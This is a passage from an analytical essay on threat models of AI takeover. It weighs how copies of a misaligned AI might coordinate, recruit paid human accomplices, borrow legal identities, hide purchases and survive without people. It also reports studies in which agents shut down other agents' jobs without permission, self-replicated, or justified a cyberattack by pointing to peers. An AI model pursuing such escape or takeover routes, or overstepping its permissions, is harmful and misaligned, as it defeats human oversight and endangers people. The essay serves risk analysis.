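| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,000 hours (42 days) |

Going from a thousand instances to a million saves about six hours. Two hundred people working 40-hour weeks would need about 64 weeks, including the waiting, so the thousand instances are about nine times as fast. That is still a large advantage, since defenders would have seven weeks to notice the operation instead of more than a year.

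Copying increases the number of operations an AI can run more than it speeds up any one of them. If the AI divided its thousand instances into a hundred groups of ten, each group would need 1,820 hours to finish an operation. The AI could therefore complete a hundred operations in 76 days, compared with 50 days for a single operation using all thousand instances. For an attacker who needs only one success, the extra attempts could matter much more than the delay.

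The formula exaggerates the delay if instances can do useful work while they wait, and it treats D as fixed. Amodei lists several limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from people and laws, and the laws of physics. He compares adding intelligence under these limits to hiring more pilots for an air force that has run out of planes. But he expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by inventing a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals.

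Amodei argues that the main shortage in biology is talent. A small number of researchers made many of the most important discoveries, often more than one each, and some discoveries could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This is good evidence that more insight would have helped, but weaker evidence about how quickly anyone could carry out a particular project, because a scientist with the right idea must still wait for cells to grow.

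A misaligned AI might face fewer delays than Amodei's geniuses because it would have no reason to follow rules on clinical trials or planning permission. But it would have to work in secret, which would use up some of the time it saved.

AI research may involve less waiting than biology. Globaia reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent faster AI research over the next 12 months. METR acknowledged that it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, a population of copies could improve AI systems much faster than it could build a weapon, and the better systems might then need fewer experiments.

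### Shared skills and shared blind spots

A state that wants a thousand expert hackers must find them, check their backgrounds and train them for years. Once a model has the skill, its developer can start a thousand copies in minutes.

They also have the same weaknesses. Suppose that a reviewer overlooks 10 percent of the flaws in a plan. Three people who make unrelated mistakes would all overlook the same flaw only 0.1 percent of the time:

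0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If half of a model's oversights are flaws that no copy can detect, then three copies will all overlook about 5 percent of flaws, and even three million copies will not get that below 5 percent. The hundred parallel hacking operations could fail together for the same reason, and a defender who found a way to fool one copy could try it on all the others.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, observed both problems in a simple simulation. Each agent had a job to complete on one of two servers. One server had failed and recovered, but an out-of-date status report still listed it as unavailable. When 12 agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 had only their basic instructions, or a reminder of the rules, none tried the recovered server. When they were given a more detailed status report and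 a 69-word note explaining that the server could recover, 99 percent tried it, but in 11 of 12 groups they then left the other server idle.

In another test, nine agents learned that a request to the recovered server had succeeded. It could process six jobs and the other server two, so the number of jobs completed was

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

where m agents chose the recovered server and b chose the other. The best possible result was eight. But when the Haiku agents had the note about recovery, all nine chose the recovered server in every one of 24 trials, and completed six jobs. Any agent that had switched would have been certain to succeed, instead of having a two-in-three chance.

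All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number, without explaining what it was for, was enough to spread them out. The agents could not talk to one another and had no common goal, so copies planning an attack together would probably do better, though they would still have to realize that they were all about to do the same thing.

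### How teams of agents perform

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied copies that did have a common goal. They asked either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

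Software written by teams of Claude Mythos Preview copies caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than software written by a single copy. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So neither a model's behaviour on its own nor its team's behaviour on another task reliably predicted how a team of its copies would behave.

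Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each programmer kept to its own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, but making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements mostly did.

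The teams made worse choices than the single agent even though no copy had worse values. A country of geniuses could similarly cause harm that none of its members would choose alone. Diffusion of responsibility could also weaken copies planning a takeover, because each might complete its own task without noticing that the whole plan was failing.

Coordination is harder when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64 percent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82 to 25 percent for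 GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

Some of these failures had simple remedies. Teams of Claude models whose leader was told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent when there were four or eight users, but the largest teams did not. In a test on booking urgent patients at a full clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the single agent's 84.3 percent. But the researchers had to work out a separate remedy for each setting.

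Large teams of AI agents can succeed on real projects. Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They also cite research in which coordination made agents less accurate on sequential tasks, the part of a job that extra copies help with least.

None of these experiments used anywhere near 50 million agents. Sixteen agents can form 120 pairs, but 50 million can form more than a thousand trillion, so they could not coordinate by all talking to one another. If each manager directed ten others, a chain of command for 50 million would need about eight levels. Agents could pass messages down it very quickly, but a misunderstanding near the top could affect millions of them.

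### Whether the copies would share aims

Calling the population a country makes it easy to think of it as a single actor. Amodei admits that the geniuses could have a wide range of motives, from complete obedience to something strange and alien. The 2022 essay assumes that the AIs would coordinate against humanity and discusses what would happen next. One reader objected that even slightly different goals might break up an alliance between powerful AIs. The writer had no clear answer, but thought the AIs would be reasonably likely to share goals if developers built them all with similar methods.

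Amodei uses the same reasoning to doubt that good AIs would restrain bad ones. Companies share training techniques, which may fail in the same way everywhere, and many systems may be built from a few base models. One percent of the 50 million AIs in his scenario would be half a million, and he adds that even a small misaligned minority could be dangerous if it used weapons that are hard to defend against.

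Copies with identical weights can still have different goals. If each copy's goal is to complete its own user's work, their goals conflict whenever there isn't enough computing power for everyone. In Paliskara and colleagues' budget test, agents running on GPT and Qwen models shut down or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Copies would have a common cause only if their goal was about something they all shared, such as the model's survival or a particular future for the world.

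Copies may also imitate one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing a real cyberattack by pointing to what its peers were doing.

A conspiracy of copies would face a different risk of betrayal from a human one. If each of 50 million people had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting a plot, about 50 would report it on average, and the plot would almost certainly be exposed. Copies in the same situation tend to make the same decision, so none might report it, or most might refuse to take part and the plot would collapse at once. But their situations would not be identical, and copies of Qwen agreed to replicate themselves in some runs and refused in others. One informant with good evidence could be enough to expose the plot. Developers could use this uncertainty by offering some instances a chance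 to report the others.

### A country without territory

In *A Country of Geniuses*, Hagens finds the metaphor useful but thinks it leaves out important features of the world AI is entering, including its constraints and fragilities. One can take this objection further. A real country has land, farms and power stations, and institutions such as courts and a currency that let millions of strangers cooperate. The AIs in a datacentre depend on its owner for electricity and chips, and start with only the rules their operators give them.

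Population is a poor measure of power even among real countries. South Korea has about 50 million people and Nigeria more than 200 million, but South Korea's economy is several times as large as Nigeria's. Intelligence explains little of such differences, which come much more from history, institutions and accumulated capital. Amodei's geniuses would be highly intelligent but would at first have little of these other advantages.

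Defenders of the comparison have a good reply about the economy. Amodei never claims that the analogy is perfect, and he expects the geniuses to divide their efforts among software, hacking, physical research, relationships and statecraft. In the 2022 essay, the AIs do not have to build an economy from nothing, because companies have already put them to work throughout the human one. They might earn enough to create a "virtual economy" at least as large as that of humans. (Both writers also think an AI could act through people and machines if it had no body.)

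Copies might also acquire institutions faster than people do. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their teams something like a safety department by making a few changes to the instructions, while a human organization might need months to hire and train one. But some equally plausible arrangements did not work reliably, such as mutual review. A new population of AIs would have to discover which rules it needed, and it could learn quickly only from problems that appeared quickly. It might learn within hours how to divide computing power, but take much longer to find out whether its human allies would stay loyal.

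The reply about territory is weaker. The 2022 essay suggests that AIs could set up a headquarters on property that human allies owned on paper, and expand it until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs would then have much of what makes a country hard to defeat. But they would first need to find the allies and keep the site secret or protected while it was still easy to shut down, and having 50 million copies would not guarantee either.

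## Bodies, legal identity and social standing

Cortés could walk into Tenochtitlan, and Madoff could open a bank account under a name that Wall Street trusted. An AI model starts with neither a body nor a name that a bank would accept. Some writers on AI risk think it could get what it lacked by hiring or tricking people, while others think the lack would hold it back for years.

### What people have before they begin

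An AI can manage without a standing asset if something else does the same job.

| Asset | What it does | What an AI could use instead | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Moves things and proves that someone is present | Hired people, robots, hijacked machines | Helpers want wages and may talk; robots still fail often |
| Legal name | Tells banks, employers and landlords whom they are dealing with | A stolen, rented or invented identity | Cheap online, expensive where someone checks in person |
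| Bank account | Receives and sends money | Cryptocurrency, a payment service or another person's account | The account holder wants a fee and could keep everything |
| Right to own and sign | Lets courts enforce a deal | A company with a human owner on paper | The owner could sell the company or close it |
| Office | Makes strangers obey | Influence over an office-holder, or forged orders | Ends when the office-holder changes his mind or someone checks |
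| Reputation | Persuades people to skip their checks | Good work, false reviews or the developer's brand | Slow to earn and easy to lose |
| Personal ties | Lead people to take risks for each other | Online friendships, or the ties of someone it has recruited | Slow to build, and weak when the stakes are high |
| Exposure to punishment | Makes promises believable | Payment in advance, or a deposit | Ties up money and cannot cover promises about the distant future |

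A person usually has several of these assets at once, such as a body and a legal identity. A customer who shows a passport at a bank counter uses their body and legal name to open an account. An AI that hired this customer could use all three, so lacking all three may be little worse for the AI than lacking one. But the customer would control the AI's access to all of them.

An official position is harder for an AI to borrow than a body or a legal identity. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant asked why an AI could not become a dictator without superhuman intelligence or charisma, as Stalin did. The other replied that Stalin was already general secretary of the Communist Party and that he spent years making and breaking alliances. Rank also matters in coups, where members of the political elite succeed far more often than other officers.

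### Promises that nobody can enforce

People who can be punished can make more credible promises. A borrower who could lose his house, for example, gets a cheaper loan because the bank believes he will repay it. An AI has no house to lose and cannot go to prison, so it cannot reassure others in this way.

Suppose that a helper wants $1,000 for a risky errand, and that the AI offers to pay afterwards. If the helper thinks the chance of being paid is q, the AI must offer at least

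$1,000 / q

If q is 60 percent, that is about $1,667. The AI could avoid the extra cost by paying in advance, but then the helper might keep the money and do nothing, and the AI could not sue. Paying in small instalments reduces the risk for both sides. A reputation would also help. If people treated thousands of instances as one trader, each instance would have a strong reason to pay, because failing to pay one helper could damage the reputation they all share.

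Larger promises are harder to make credible. The 2022 essay that estimated several hundred million copies suggests that AIs could recruit allies by saying, perhaps truthfully, that they would probably end up in charge and would treat their helpers better. Let w be what the AI gives up by keeping its promise, and V what it would lose by breaking it. An AI that cares only about its own goals keeps the promise if V > w. Before a takeover, V is large because the AI still needs help. Afterwards, V may be close to zero, since nobody could punish the AI and it might not need people.

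Human dictators have the same problem, but a general who helps one into power still has his soldiers, so betraying him remains risky. An AI's allies would want similar leverage, such as control of its power supply. Giving them this would make the AI's promises more believable, but it would also make the AI easier to stop.

### Acting through people and machines

The 2022 essay asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilization using only the Internet. It argues that people should worry about them even though none could set foot on Earth, because they could earn money from research and trading, recruit allies by persuasion or blackmail, and operate robots and military equipment remotely. AIs could do the same. The essay adds that renting servers generally doesn't require anyone to appear in person, so a few escaped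 copies of an AI with some human allies might look like an ordinary trading firm.

The comparison with a hostile population on another planet is a good way to separate bodily presence from everything else such a population might have. But people on another planet have their own power stations, which nobody on Earth can switch off. The comparison is therefore much better suited to an AI that already has the protected headquarters the essay imagines than to one that is still looking for it.

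Amodei says the best counterargument to his claim that a country of AI geniuses could take over the world is that they lack bodies. He answers that they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He also doubts that control requires physical presence, because people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. In a footnote, he adds that AIs could manipulate large numbers of people or "simply pay" them.

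Amodei is right that strangers act for one another every day. A warehouse worker may follow instructions from a director he will never meet. But the company has paid him every month, and a court would probably order it to pay if it stopped. His obedience shows that a director need not be physically present, but it is much weaker evidence that a director could manage without a company, a payroll and a legal system.

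### Power stations, spare parts and time

In the same online debate, the participant who had answered the question about Stalin argued that the hard part of a takeover is automating enough of the economy that the AI no longer needs people, not killing them. Without workers to maintain it, the electricity grid would fail within days and the AI would have no power after two weeks at most, so an AI that released a deadly pandemic too early would destroy itself.

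The other participant replied with an extreme case in which every human suddenly died, leaving one AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with its own solar panel and controlling two robots. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips for decades. The robots could collect more of both from empty houses and build more robots from scavenged parts. The AI would need a long time to start manufacturing new chips, but with no humans left, it could take that time. The sceptic had assumed that the AI depended on the grid, and conceded that one with its own power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

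The remaining disagreement was about how long this would take and what equipment the AI would need at the start. Two robots become about two million after 20 doublings, which would take 20 months if they doubled every month and 20 years if they doubled every year. Nobody knows the real doubling time, because no robot has yet built a working copy of itself from scrap.

Delaying a dangerous AI matters more while people are still alive to use the extra time. The sceptic thought that safeguards inside AI companies would be much more effective if an escaped copy could achieve little on its own for months or years. The sceptic also described how AIs could get around this limit by leaving the economy running and waiting for people to automate it.

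An AI that needed human workers would not necessarily be weak. Occupying armies have often relied on local engineers to keep the electricity running, and many engineers kept working because their own families needed it. Workers can use an employer's dependence against it only if they know whom they are working for and can stop together. Myanmar's civil servants met both conditions in 2021, and their strike made the country much harder to govern but did not remove the army from power.

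### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea's remote-work schemes show how much skilled people can do without appearing in person. For years, the country has sent thousands of programmers to find remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and it takes most of their pay. The schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to a US Treasury figure cited in Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*.

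North Korean programmers can do the work, but they need help from people in the United States because American employers send new staff a laptop, pay them through a bank and expect them to be in the country. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) describes how Christina Chapman met these expectations for workers at 309 American companies. She ran a *laptop farm* in her home, where she kept the companies' laptops running, each with a note naming the employer and the stolen identity used. She also received wages in her own accounts, forged payroll cheques, and posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad. A senior FBI official said that even North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens".

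Court cases also show how little this help costs.

| American helpers | What the scheme earned | What the helpers received | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | More than $17 million | $176,850 | 1% |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | 14% |
| Three men charged in Georgia | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 | 5% |
| Erick Prince | More than $943,069 | $89,000 | 9% |
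| Matthew Knoot | More than $250,000 | $15,100 | 6% |

Chapman's figure comes from Fortune (2025), which reported that the court ordered her to pay back exactly what she had charged the North Koreans. Prince had co-defendants, so the helpers in his case may together have received more than 9 percent.

The helpers took most of the legal risk. Chapman was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison, so she made about $21,000 for each year of her sentence. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports that Knoot and Prince each received 18 months. An AI could presumably hire helpers for similar pay, since the North Koreans had nothing special to offer them.

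Some helpers did much more than host laptops. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang managed at least five other people who hosted them. He and Zhenxing Wang set up shell companies that had no employees but received millions of dollars in their accounts. Kejia Wang also travelled to China twice in 2023 to discuss the scheme with people including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. An AI would have had to find a manager like him without a former classmate's connection.

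An AI might have used a business like the one run by Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian whose website sold and rented stolen identities to strangers. According to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*, he managed up to 871 identities. He also gave clients access to money-transfer services, so they did not have to open an American bank account in person. Strict checks at one bank offer little protection if a payment company elsewhere has looser ones.

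As employers ask for more proof that a worker is real, North Korea hires more people to provide it. The Justice Department reported in November 2025 that two of the Georgia defendants, one of them a serving soldier, had taken drug tests in place of workers abroad. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, summarizes an FBI warning that Americans now also appear on camera, attend interviews and submit fingerprints. Many of those approached are short of money, and the recruiters may claim to be people displaced by the war in Ukraine. The workers abroad can't sue companies that refuse to pay, and hired helpers have turned up to threaten such companies instead.

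North Korean IT workers have advantages that an AI acting alone would lack, above all a state that trains them and keeps them out of reach of foreign police. But an AI could do the actual job itself, which the workers increasingly pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria to do, and it would write better English than many of the workers. However, the Japanese Ministry of Finance's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, lists warning signs that an AI could easily trigger, such as unnaturally long working hours and an account that seems to have several people behind it.

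This arrangement would also be hard to scale. Investigators found more than 90 laptops in Chapman's home. If each of the ten thousand programming instances in the earlier example took a job like this, the AI would need about 110 homes like hers, each with an owner who could talk to the police. In one week of September 2026, American investigators targeted more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig. The AI would probably do better to sell all its work through one company with a human director.

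The five schemes in the table earned about $24 million over several years, or 3 percent of the Treasury's estimate for 2024 alone. They are a small sample, limited to schemes that investigators discovered. Some remote workers could have managed without any helper, and they would be the hardest to catch. Still, North Korea keeps paying accomplices and giving them more to do, which would be unlikely if its workers could manage without them.

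### Borrowed accounts and hired hands

Many AI agents can now act under a legal name because their users lend them one. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request each time. To a shop, an order from a Dot looks like an order from a customer with a card and an address. In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos 5 had no such user and failed to get the money for a phone number.

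The name still belongs to the user, who can read the bank statement and disconnect the agent. A misaligned agent could spend modest sums this way, but it would need an excuse for a large or strange purchase. Agents that buy supplies for companies could hide such purchases more easily, because a company may pay thousands of invoices a month and no single employee reads them all.

The law mostly treats an AI agent as its user's tool. Software has long been able to form contracts under American law, but those contracts bind the person or company using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

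Companies, however, are already legal persons. Some legal scholars have argued that the last human owner of an American company could withdraw and leave software in charge of it. Courts might not accept this, but an AI would not need their approval if it could find someone willing to own a company on paper and ask few questions.

Agents can also hire people directly. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a marketplace that opened in February 2026, where agents pay people in cryptocurrency to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. heise online's *Rent a human* gives the site's own figure of more than 500,000 registered people from over a hundred countries. An agent can search their profiles by skill or location and write to the one it chooses.

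Registrations are poor evidence of how much work agents hand out. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing. According to heise online, some of the requests are nonsense and humans write some of the others. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists a team of three at RentAHuman. The company says it has moved on to practical trials, including a laundromat that an AI manages, partly to learn how agents spend money and recover from failures. So plenty of people are willing to work for an AI, at least on harmless errands, but there is much less evidence that an AI can organize them to do anything complicated.

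### How reliable robots are

Robots would let an AI act physically without human helpers who might tell others. Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. General-purpose language models can also control robots, although less well. Artificial Analysis tested several of them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

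These rates fall quickly over a long job. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins everything, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. Twenty steps at 96 percent give

0.96^20 ≈ 0.44

At a 61 percent success rate per step, even a five-step task would succeed only about 8 percent of the time. A robot that can notice a mistake and try again does much better. Some mistakes are easy to fix, such as dropping a car part, but spilling a culture in a laboratory may set the work back by weeks.

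The Mercedes-Benz robot also worked in a factory that people had built, powered and stocked with parts, which is a different sort of task from repairing an unfamiliar generator in the rain. A robot belongs to someone who can switch it off, so an AI would have to hijack it or buy it using one of the borrowed names.

### Which gaps are closing

Engineers are narrowing the gap between AI and humans in physical ability, and people can already be hired cheaply to do much of the physical work that AI can't. AI will probably take longer to gain the hands-on skill that weapons work requires, because neither warehouse robots nor strangers hired through an online marketplace have it.

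People are giving AI agents more access to money and accounts, mainly because they find the agents useful. Users could revoke that access at any time, but they are unlikely to while the agents save them trouble.

Legal identity depends on choices by governments, banks and employers. The joint alert on North Korea urges online work platforms to require in-person interviews and examine identity documents closely. Such checks would force an AI to find a separate accomplice for each account, instead of one for hundreds. But they would burden honest people who work remotely or live far from an office, so many platforms may decide not to require them. Strict checks also do little to stop a willing accomplice with a genuine passport.

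People could come to trust a model more without any change in the law. An official who has received good advice from a model for three years may start to sign whatever it drafts, and his subordinates will obey because he signed it. The model would then have some of the power of his office without holding the office, until he or someone above him began to check the drafts.

How capable an AI acting alone must be to do harm depends heavily on the legal identity and social standing people have already given it. A model that escapes onto rented servers needs to be good enough at deception and management to find and keep human partners. A model that already handles a large company's purchasing has a legal name, a bank account and suppliers who answer its emails from the start, so it could do harm with much less skill. Its developer can find out exactly which of these things it has.

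## Survivorship bias and the missing failures

The cases that researchers can study are not a fair sample. Cortés is famous because he won, and people know about Christina Chapman's laptop farm because investigators found it. Other commanders tried what Cortés did and failed, and some laptop farms are probably still running. A capability requirement based on the known cases can therefore be wrong even if the facts of each case are right.

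*Survivorship bias* is the error of drawing lessons from those who succeeded without counting those who tried the same thing and failed. During the Second World War, the American military was inclined to armour bombers where returning planes had the most holes, but the statistician Abraham Wald assumed that enemy fire hit all parts of a plane about equally. He concluded that the parts with few holes were the vulnerable ones, because planes hit there had mostly not come back. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds little evidence for the more dramatic versions of this story, but one of Wald's colleagues did describe the reasoning in print.

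### Choosing cases by their outcome

Political scientists call a closely related mistake *selection on the dependent variable*, in which a researcher picks cases because they had the outcome the study is trying to explain. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) demonstrates the mistake with a theory about economic growth. Scholars had often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers. Many concluded that repressing labour helps a developing country grow.

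Geddes scored developing countries on labour repression, from 1 for free unions and regular strikes to 4 for banned unions or severe violence against workers. She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth in East Asia but only 7 percent across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory that repression helps growth, since other factors could be hiding a real effect, but the evidence for it was much weaker than the famous cases had suggested.

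Choosing East Asian countries had much the same effect as choosing countries for their fast growth, even if a researcher chose them only for their location. They grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa.

Geddes also tested part of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions, which relied mainly on France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that foreign military threats help set off revolutions in countries with certain kinds of landowners and villages. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that fitted this description and found eight cases in which one had lost a war and either been invaded or lost territory. Only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, led to a revolution within 20 years.

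Studies of winners are still useful for learning how something happens and for suggesting causes, as Geddes acknowledges. Cortés's conquest is good evidence that a small force can gain power through local allies. But a researcher would also have to study failed expeditions to estimate how often a force like his would succeed.

### Three winners in a hundred

Suppose that 100 forces of equal strength each try to overthrow a state, and three succeed. Someone who studies only the three winners may conclude that this much strength is enough, but the success rate is 3 percent. Adding a few well-known failures does not solve the problem. If historians have written about all three winners and only five of the 97 losers, the success rate will appear to be three in eight, or 38 percent.

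As in the earlier example of 100 hacking operations, a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. With 50 independent attempts at 3 percent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.97^50 ≈ 0.78, or 78 percent

A government deciding on precautions should care more about the 78 percent than the 3 percent.

A long series of failures is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts would all fail about 37 percent of the time. Another fifty attempts would still have a 39 percent chance of producing at least one success.

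These calculations assume that one attempt does not affect another, but a failed attempt often warns the defenders. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found three more incidents. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo suggests that the Aztecs would probably have crushed Cortés, and much larger expeditions too, if they had watched the Spaniards in Spain and the Caribbean for twenty years beforehand.

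Copies of an AI also tend to fail in the same way. Suppose a plan has a 6 percent chance of being workable, and each copy has a 50 percent chance of carrying out a workable plan. Each attempt then has a 3 percent chance of success, as before, but fifty attempts are barely more likely than five to produce a success, because they all fail if the plan is unworkable.

| How the 50 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
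|---|---|
| Independent, with a 3 percent chance each | 78% |
| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 26% |
| All use one plan, which has a 6 percent chance of working at all | 6% |

Attackers can also learn from failures, which raises their chance of success. Pizarro conquered Peru on his third expedition down the Pacific coast, and he interviewed Cortés beforehand. An AI could do the same if it survived its first failure or left notes that later copies could find.

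### Whether Kokotajlo picked only winners

Kokotajlo anticipates the objection that he cherry-picked Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. He accepts that some of history's many great conquerors may just have been lucky. But he thinks it can't be a coincidence that three came from the same small region within a few decades, followed by dozens of others who were less successful but still did very well. He also argues that there were few failures to leave out, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to control.

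Someone at Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk asked him about failed conquistadors. He guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation "or something". He added that this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too.

Two of the failures were large expeditions under experienced commanders. Pánfilo de Narváez had helped conquer Cuba and had led the force its governor sent to arrest Cortés. Texas State University reports that 400 men and 80 horses reached Florida with him in 1528. The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World* reports that four of the 300 Spaniards who went to settle there survived.

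Hernando de Soto, a veteran of the conquest of Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with 600 men and 300 horses (National Park Service, *Hernando de Soto*). He had more than three times as many men as Pizarro had when capturing Atahualpa, and he took chiefs hostage, as Cortés and Pizarro had done with emperors. The National Park Service's *De Soto Expedition* puts his losses in one battle, at Mabila, at 200 dead and 150 wounded. He died of a fever in 1542, and about 311 of the expedition's 700 members survived, having found neither the riches they wanted nor a place to settle. An early verdict was that he had gone about for years "thinking it would be like Peru" (quoted in the National Park Service's *De Soto National Memorial*).

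Narváez's failure both harmed and helped de Soto. One chief was so angry at Narváez that he meant to kill four Spanish captives, but one of them, Juan Ortiz, survived and later became de Soto's interpreter.

Pedro de Mendoza's expedition further south, to the Río de la Plata, also failed. Most of its members died of disease, hunger or attacks within a year, according to Kicza (1992), *Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion*. The survivors fled upriver to the Guaraní, who wanted allies against their neighbours, and founded the town of Asunción. Kicza writes that most Spanish expeditions had 250 to 500 men, and that seizing the local ruler had been standard practice since the conquest of the Canary Islands. But Spanish expeditions had little success against the desert, mountain and jungle peoples on the empire's frontiers.

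The Portuguese also lost battles close to home. In July 1515, the year Afonso secured Hormuz, a Portuguese force of 8,000 men and 200 ships tried to build a fort at Mamora in Morocco and lost about half of both. In 1578, King Sebastian took some 23,000 men to Morocco. Nearly all of them were killed or captured in one battle, during which Sebastian disappeared.

Kokotajlo could reply that Florida had no empire to seize and that the armies in Morocco were not small. The first reply is good if the aim is to learn how often a small force defeats a centralized empire. This narrower class may be more relevant to AI because modern states are also centralized, but two American empires are too few to give a reliable success rate. The Portuguese defeats in Morocco fit his view that experience was decisive, since the Moroccans had been fighting the Portuguese for a century. The defeats also suggest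 that Portuguese ships, guns and cunning were not enough against an opponent who knew them well.

His argument from region and period has the same weakness as the studies of East Asia, since anyone looking at sixteenth-century Iberia would do so because of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. If thirty expeditions each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least three successes would be 59 percent. Cortés and Pizarro also count as fewer than two independent cases, because Pizarro learned from Cortés.

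Afonso is better evidence, since Kokotajlo had never heard of him when he predicted a third case. But Kokotajlo was looking for another success, and a search for failures in the same decades would have found Narváez. In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo recalled reading that 19 of 21 attempts to conquer India had succeeded, "or something like that". He gave no source, and such a list could easily leave out invaders who turned back at the first defeat.

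Kokotajlo's cases therefore show that a small force can take over a large state, but not that a force with a modest advantage usually will. The failed expeditions are a strong reason to doubt the second claim.

### Successes that nobody hears about

Conquerors advertise their successes, but spies and fraudsters hide theirs, so public records understate how often spies and fraudsters succeed. Suppose police catch 50 of 100 spies. If the public eventually hears about 40 of those who were caught and five of those who weren't, only 11 percent of the spies it knows about will have escaped capture, although half of all the spies did.

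Melita Norwood, a British secretary, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The public found out in 1999, when she was 87, and only because a KGB archivist had defected with his notes. Some attempts to control governments may also have stayed hidden. A reader of Kokotajlo's piece suggested that modern takeovers might happen quietly, for example through blackmail. If so, researchers may be overestimating the ability such work requires, because they mostly see the people who were not good enough to stay hidden.

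Many capable people also never try. Kicza reports that conquistadors who had acquired land, workers or a business typically showed no wish to join another dangerous expedition. New expeditions drew recent arrivals and men who had missed out the last time. The number of attempts therefore depended on poverty and ambition as well as ability. An AI with an unusual goal might not be satisfied with a comfortable position, so the rarity of human attempts is weak evidence that AI attempts would be rare.

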